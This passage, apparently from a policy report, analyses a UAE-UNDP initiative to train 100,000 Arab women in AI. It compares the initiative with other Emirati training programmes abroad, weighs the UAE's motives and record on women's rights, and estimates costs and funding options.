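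Qatar published six draft digital policies in December 2025, less than a month after the launch. *MCIT unveils national policies to advance digital economy* (Johnson, 2025) links them to Qatar's own national plan for 2030. The ministry helped launch the framework and may have drawn on it, but the short interval suggests that most of the drafting was done before the launch. Qatar also has far more money and staff for such work than the countries the framework is mainly meant to help.

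UNDP plans a Regional Digital Policy Facility that would offer governments assessments, comparisons with other countries and technical help. In September it was still a proposal. If UNDP sets it up, the facility could be the most useful part of the effort, since a small ministry may lack the lawyers and analysts to turn general guidance into a draft law.

The women's initiative could use this work. Women in AI helped with the Doha forum, where participants also discussed women's role in AI, according to Qatar News Agency's *Digital and AI Policy Leaders Forum Wraps Up in Doha*. Elina Silén, a UNDP manager who contributed to the framework, joined the main discussion in Doha and chaired a panel at the Dubai launch. UNDP could add indicators on women to the framework before governments finish their national plans, instead of writing a separate model policy.

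### What persuades governments to change a law

UNDP has a more direct record in law reform. *Regional Programme 2025 Results* reports that UNDP supported 14 legal reforms that year in Egypt, Kuwait, Jordan, Oman and Somalia, on labour law and violence against women. Four of these five countries are among the six leading reformers in the World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026*. Somalia, for example, lifted bans on women working in certain sectors.

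The overlap suggests that UNDP chose countries where change was possible, and UNDP may have helped bring it about. But UNDP doesn't explain what its support involved. Commenting on a draft and writing most of it would each count as one reform. The governments might also have acted without UNDP's support.

Data can lead to a new law when money is also involved, as happened in Jordan. The World Bank used its index in a series of lending operations that supported reforms there. The reforms banned sex discrimination and sexual harassment at work for the first time and ended restrictions on women working in industrial jobs. In this type of lending, a government receives money for its budget after it makes agreed changes, which gives it a strong reason to finish them.

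UNDP has announced no such incentive for the women's initiative, but it lists the World Bank and the Islamic Development Bank as partners in its digital work in the region. If either bank made a loan conditional on a reform that came out of a national dialogue, such as a childcare subsidy or a rule on loan data, the finance ministry would have a reason to attend. Without money or a domestic campaign behind it, a model policy will mostly help governments that already want the reform.

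## What does the UAE gain, and who will pay?

The UAE's clearest gain is a reputation for sharing AI skills and supporting women. The UAE may also gain goodwill from other governments and new users for Emirati technology. Nobody has published a budget or named a funder. A rough estimate puts the cost at $2 million for self-study courses and small grants, or about $25 million for tutors, technical courses and large grants. UNDP's unrestricted funding fell by almost a quarter in 2025, so the money will probably have to come from a donor that wants to fund this particular programme, most obviously the UAE.

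### The UAE's other training programmes abroad

In the second half of 2026, Emirati organisations announced several AI training programmes for people in other countries, including the women's initiative.

| Programme | Announced | Target | Who is to deliver it |
|---|---|---|---|
| African women's digital leadership | July | none published | General Women's Union, an Emirati state body |
| Lebanon | September | 1 million people | The two governments; no teaching organisation named |
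| Arab employees | November | 25 million people | A Dubai government school, with Oxford University and UNESCO |
| Dominican Republic | November | 1 million scholarships | ITLA, a Dominican technology institute |
| Arab women in AI | November | 100,000 women | AI Office, UNDP and Women in AI |

The targets add up to more than 27 million people. By early December 2026, no count of learners had been found for any of the five.

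Al Bayan's *Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government Launches Programme to Train 25 Million Arab Employees in AI* (2026) reported the largest target on 19 November, in the same week as the women's initiative. If UNDP's participation rates are right, 25 million people is nearly a fifth of the region's labour force.

#### Lebanon

The UAE's foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, and Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, agreed on the Lebanese programme in New York in September. It will teach a million people to use generative AI and write prompts, according to The National's *UAE and Lebanon launch AI training initiative* (2026). That is more than one in six people in the country. Lebanese of all ages and occupations can take part, according to the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1's *UAE to equip one million Lebanese in AI skills under new partnership*.

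The programme was called "One Million Lebanese AI Experts" in September, but its name changed within two months. When the governments launched it in Beirut in late November, the Emirati news site 24 gave an Arabic name that translates roughly as "One Million Lebanese AI Prompters". The second name is more accurate because the course teaches people to use chatbots.

The UAE's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, not the AI Office, organised the visit to Beirut. The Lebanese training is part of an exchange programme that the UAE has run since 2018 to share its methods of government with dozens of countries. The deputy chief executive of the Dubai Future Foundation, which already has a course called One Million Prompters, travelled with the delegation. Lebanon may therefore receive a version of that course, though neither government has confirmed it.

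The only progress figures are for earlier work. An Emirati minister, Ohood Al Roumi, said the UAE and Lebanon had held 99 workshops and delivered 2,000 hours of training since May 2025, according to Xinhua's *Lebanon, UAE launch initiatives to expand AI use, modernize public administration* (2026). Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, asked for a joint roadmap with clear deadlines, which suggests the governments had not yet agreed on one.

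Lebanon's AI minister, Kamal Shehadi, said that training a million more people in AI could raise the share of the population using it from 27%, a figure he attributed to Microsoft, to between 45% and 50%, Xinhua reported. This would require most of the million to be people who don't use AI now and who start using it after the course. Free AI courses may attract many people who already use it. In Salman (2026), *Lebanon banks on mass AI training to rebuild its economy*, Shehadi also described a first target of 1.1 million people and a later one of at least half the population.

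#### The Dominican Republic

Officials signed the Dominican agreements on 20 November 2026 in front of President Luis Abinader. The programme, AI Prompt, offers a million scholarships to the general public, according to Dominican Today's *The Dominican Republic signs agreements to provide training in artificial intelligence* (2026). The National's *UAE to train 1 million AI coders in Dominican Republic* (2026) calls the trainees "coders", but the Dominican government describes something much simpler.

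Two other agreements accompany the scholarships. *RD firma acuerdo con Emiratos Árabes Unidos para formar a dominicanos* (Rosario, 2026) reports that one supports digital education for 130,000 students and 25,000 teachers. The other introduces an Emirati method of carrying out existing policies in cycles of 90 to 100 days. The two governments are also working together on airports, customs and a single health record.

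The Dominican government had its own plan to train a million people in AI before it signed with the UAE, according to Dominican Today's *Government seeks to train one million Dominicans* (2026). The UAE is therefore helping with a goal the country had already chosen. It is unclear whether the scholarships will add a second million or count towards the first.

#### African women

The African programme, which the General Women's Union launched in Geneva in July 2026, is the closest in purpose to the Arab women's initiative. Al Bayan reported that women who already work in government, companies or civil society will take advanced courses in AI, data science and software development, while younger women will learn basic programming and finish with a hackathon, a short competition to build a working product.

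Emirati women are to teach. Dividing learners by experience is sensible, and the Arab initiative could copy it, but the union has not published the number of places, a budget or a list of countries.

#### Overlap with the women's initiative

These programmes could make part of the women's initiative unnecessary. If half the places in Lebanon go to women, 500,000 Lebanese women will learn to write prompts. If the organisers of the women's initiative divided its places equally among countries, Lebanon would get 5,000. The initiative would add more there by offering technical courses and start-up grants than by repeating introductory training.

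The organisers could also count the same woman several times. A Lebanese civil servant who took one short course might count towards Lebanon's million, the 25 million Arab employees and the 100,000 women. The partners could avoid this by publishing how many of their learners came from another Emirati programme.

### Why does the UAE offer this training?

#### The UAE's own case

Emirati officials and newspapers present the training as a way to share what the UAE has learned. In a feature on the Lebanese programme, Al Bayan argued that the number of people who can use a new tool well matters most at a technological turning point. By this reasoning, a poor country that can't build its own AI models can still benefit if its people know how to use AI.

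Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, gave a more practical reason in a statement on the Lebanese launch. He said training young people and officials in AI, and encouraging them to simplify public services, would help Lebanon modernise its government. He also mentioned the two countries' historical ties. In Beirut, the two governments launched a prize for Lebanese students who design government services for mobile phones, which would put some of these skills to use.

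Al Olama made a similar argument about AI4SD, which the UAE and UNDP launched in September 2024. The website offers free AI models, data and training materials for the Arab States. UNDP (2024) quoted him as saying it would help officials, companies and aid workers pursue the UN's development goals. Al Olama and UNDP's Arab bureau had therefore worked together two years before the women's initiative. No usage figures for the site had surfaced by early December 2026.

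The governments that receive the training largely accept this account. Aoun said that Lebanon has capable people but that "what we lack are modern institutions", and he called Emirati support important. These governments' demand for the training is good evidence that it meets a need, but weaker evidence that it works, because a government that receives free courses has little reason to criticise them.

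#### Economic benefits

The UAE wants to depend less on oil, and AI is one of the industries meant to replace it. This explains its AI training at home well. In October 2025 the AI Office and Google announced AI for All, a programme for students, teachers, government employees and small companies that was to run throughout 2026. Nakache (2025) wrote in *AI for All* that generative AI could add 298 billion dirhams (about $81 billion) to the UAE's economy. Nakache runs Google's business in the region, and Google has an interest in the estimate because it sells AI products.

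Other domestic programmes followed. Abu Dhabi's AiNative training programme is for citizens, foreign residents and government staff (The National, *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills*, 2026). The federal government has recruited nine technology companies to help teach more than 80,000 employees to use AI agents (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026).

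The economic explanation is less convincing for short courses abroad. A Dominican shopkeeper who learns to use a chatbot adds nothing to the Emirati economy unless she buys an Emirati product. Advanced training could bring the UAE more, since some graduates may move to Dubai for work or start companies that seek Emirati investors. Their home countries could then lose people they need.

#### Influence and reputation

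The UAE's own documents support the view that reputation is a motive. The first of the eight objectives in its AI strategy is to build the country's reputation as a destination for AI. In 2017 the government created a Soft Power Council to improve its standing abroad. The council's chairman was Al Gergawi, whose ministry runs the exchange programme behind the Lebanese agreement.

Ghalia Al Mannai, who directs strategy at the General Women's Union, said in Geneva that the union's participation reflected the UAE's influential presence in international discussions, Al Bayan reported. She also described Emirati women as an inspiring model for others.

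The UAE can also extend this influence through technology. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi supplied six of its own AI models to AI4SD. If the women's initiative also used Emirati models in its teaching, graduates might keep using them at work. Nothing published so far shows which tools the course will use.

A sponsor's wish for influence doesn't make the training less useful, because a clerk in Tunis learns the same skills whether the sponsor wants to help her or impress her government. The motive matters more for what the sponsor measures. A large target brings publicity at launch, while a low completion rate would bring criticism years later, so a sponsor that mainly wants publicity has little reason to publish results.

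Political disputes could also restrict where Emirati organisations can work. Sudan is presumably one of the 20 countries, and its government broke off relations with the UAE in May 2025. No source found by early December 2026 shows that this has affected the initiative.

### Criticism of the UAE's record on women

Human rights organisations argue that the UAE promotes women's careers while its family law still gives men authority over women. Human Rights Watch, in *Greater Progress Needed on Women's Rights* (2021), acknowledged recent reforms but objected that a woman still needed a male guardian to conclude her marriage. It also criticised the nationality law, under which Emirati men pass citizenship to their children automatically, while the children of Emirati women and foreign men have to apply for it.

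The UAE has changed several laws in women's favour. In 2020 it required private companies to give equal pay for work of equal value, and since 2021 it has required at least one woman on the board of every company listed on its stock markets. A new family law, in effect since April 2025, lets divorced mothers keep custody until a child is 18, up from 11 for boys and 13 for girls. The law addresses only part of the criticism, because it did not end the guardian's role in Emirati women's marriages.

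Supporters judge the country by what women have achieved. Haifa Al Kaylani, a longtime campaigner for Arab women in business, praised the UAE's record in an interview, *UAE leads the way in empowering Arab women, says international advocate* (Al Nowais, 2026). She also called for closer links between universities and industry, which would address the shortage of graduate jobs more directly than another course.

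The UAE's supporters can also point to UNDP's Gender Inequality Index, where the country has ranked in the top 20 in recent years. The index combines maternal deaths, teenage births, education, work and seats in parliament. It does not measure family law, so a country can rank highly despite restrictions like those Human Rights Watch describes.

Women hold half the seats in the UAE's parliament, the Federal National Council, because the president ordered it before the 2019 election. The council advises the government and cannot pass laws by itself, but the index gives its seats the same weight as seats in a parliament that can.

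In *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights* (2022), the political scientists Elin Bjarnegård and Pär Zetterberg describe "autocratic genderwashing", in which an undemocratic government takes credit for progress on women's rights to draw attention away from its other practices. Their argument concerns autocracies in general. It is compatible with real gains, since a quota brings women into office whatever the ruler's reason for it.

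The UAE's publicity has sometimes backfired. In January 2019, officials published photographs of the country's gender balance awards, and everyone receiving one was a man. Most of the awards were for government bodies and the men were accepting them as representatives, but this also showed that men ran those bodies.

The criticism is mainly a reason to ask for evidence about the women's initiative. Learners in Morocco or Iraq do not live under Emirati family law, and a good course would help them regardless. Critics would have a stronger case if the partners held more launches without publishing results. The UAE could answer them by letting an independent organisation publish the results, including how many women dropped out.

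### What the initiative might cost

The larger of UNDP's two other regional projects, a digital programme with Qatar's communications ministry, gives an idea of the sums available. It has $37 million, but UNDP does not say how much is for training or how many people the programme will train. If the women's initiative had the same amount and spent it all on the training track, it would have $374 for each of the 99,000 women. A third of that amount would provide $125 each.

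The smaller project, for digital companies, has about $8 million. The same amount divided among 100,000 women would be $81 per woman. But 200 start-up grants of $20,000 each would use half of it and leave about $40 per woman.

The next table estimates the cost of three possible versions of the initiative. The prices are assumptions, because nobody has published real ones.

| | Self-study | With tutors | With tutors and technical courses |
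|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women who enrol | 990,000 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| Women who finish | 99,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Basic training | $1M | $5M | $5M |
| Longer courses for 10,000 of the women | none | none | $10M |
| 200 start-up grants | $1M | $4M | $10M |
| Total | $2M | $9M | $25M |
| Training cost per woman who finishes | $10 | $50 | about $150 |

The self-study version assumes that 10% of women finish and that each enrolment costs $1. The versions with tutors assume that 60% finish. Each group of 25 has a tutor who earns $15 an hour for 50 hours, or $750 in total. The longer courses cost $1,000 per woman, and the grants are $5,000, $20,000 or $50,000.

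The totals exclude managers, data allowances and the policy track. Laptops at $250 each for the 10,000 women in longer courses would add $2.5 million.

The partners could therefore claim to have trained 99,000 women for about $2 million, but most of those women would have had only a short online course and no help. For a few million dollars more, the partners could pay for tutors. They have good reason to publish the budget, because it would show more about the programme's quality than the target does.

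### Can UNDP afford it?

UNDP's income is mainly core funding, which it can spend as it chooses, and earmarked funding, which is for a project, country or subject that the donor has selected. Core funding fell 24%, from $581 million in 2024 to $442 million in 2025, according to UNDP's annual report (UNDP, 2026). It was $967 million in 2010, according to ImpactAlpha's *UNDP seeks to do more with less as SDG progress lags*.

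Earmarked funding, by contrast, rose by 6% to $4.6 billion in 2025, UNDP reports in its *Funding Compendium*. Core funding therefore fell from about 12% of combined core and earmarked funding to 9% in one year. UNDP's thematic funds, which are more flexible than most earmarked money, also shrank, from $133 million to $115 million.

The organisation is responding partly by moving almost 400 posts out of New York, about three-quarters of them to Bonn and the rest to Madrid (UNDP, *UN Development Programme to relocate a substantial share of New York-based posts*). UNDP announced the move after cuts in American funding, according to Al Arabiya's *UN development program to move 400 New York-based staff to Europe* (2026).

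Other traditional donors are cutting back too. A UNDP official told the agency's board that official aid from major donor governments fell by a record 23.1% in 2025, according to a UN transcript. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a forecast of a further 6.9% fall in 2026.

UNDP could still find the money if it considered the programme important enough. The $9 million version would cost $3 million a year, or 0.7% of UNDP's core funding in 2025. But an AI course would have to compete for that funding with UNDP's offices and its response to crises around the world. An earmarked grant from one donor would be much easier to arrange.

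### Who could provide the money?

The UAE could easily afford even the $25 million version. The AI Office appears in the launch reports but not in UNDP's earlier outline. It may have joined later as the funder, but that is only a guess, since it could be contributing courses, staff or just its name.

The countries where the women live might pay a share. Governments of countries where UNDP works provided a quarter of its resources in 2025, according to a speech to its board (UNDP, 2026). This could work in Saudi Arabia or Kuwait. Yemen and Somalia, where women most need the programme, have little money to spare, so they would get the least from it if it relied on national contributions.

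Technology companies might also contribute. Google already works with the AI Office, and Microsoft runs similar courses for women in the region. A company could provide software, teachers and certificates at little cost, but it would probably want the lessons to use its own products. The partners could accept the help and still require lessons that compare several tools.

If the initiative relied on a single funder, it would be vulnerable to a change in that funder's priorities before the end of 2029. The partners could reduce this risk by securing three years of funding before enrolment begins and setting aside part of it for follow-up surveys. Otherwise the surveys would be easy to cut if money ran short, because dropping them would not reduce the number of women trained.
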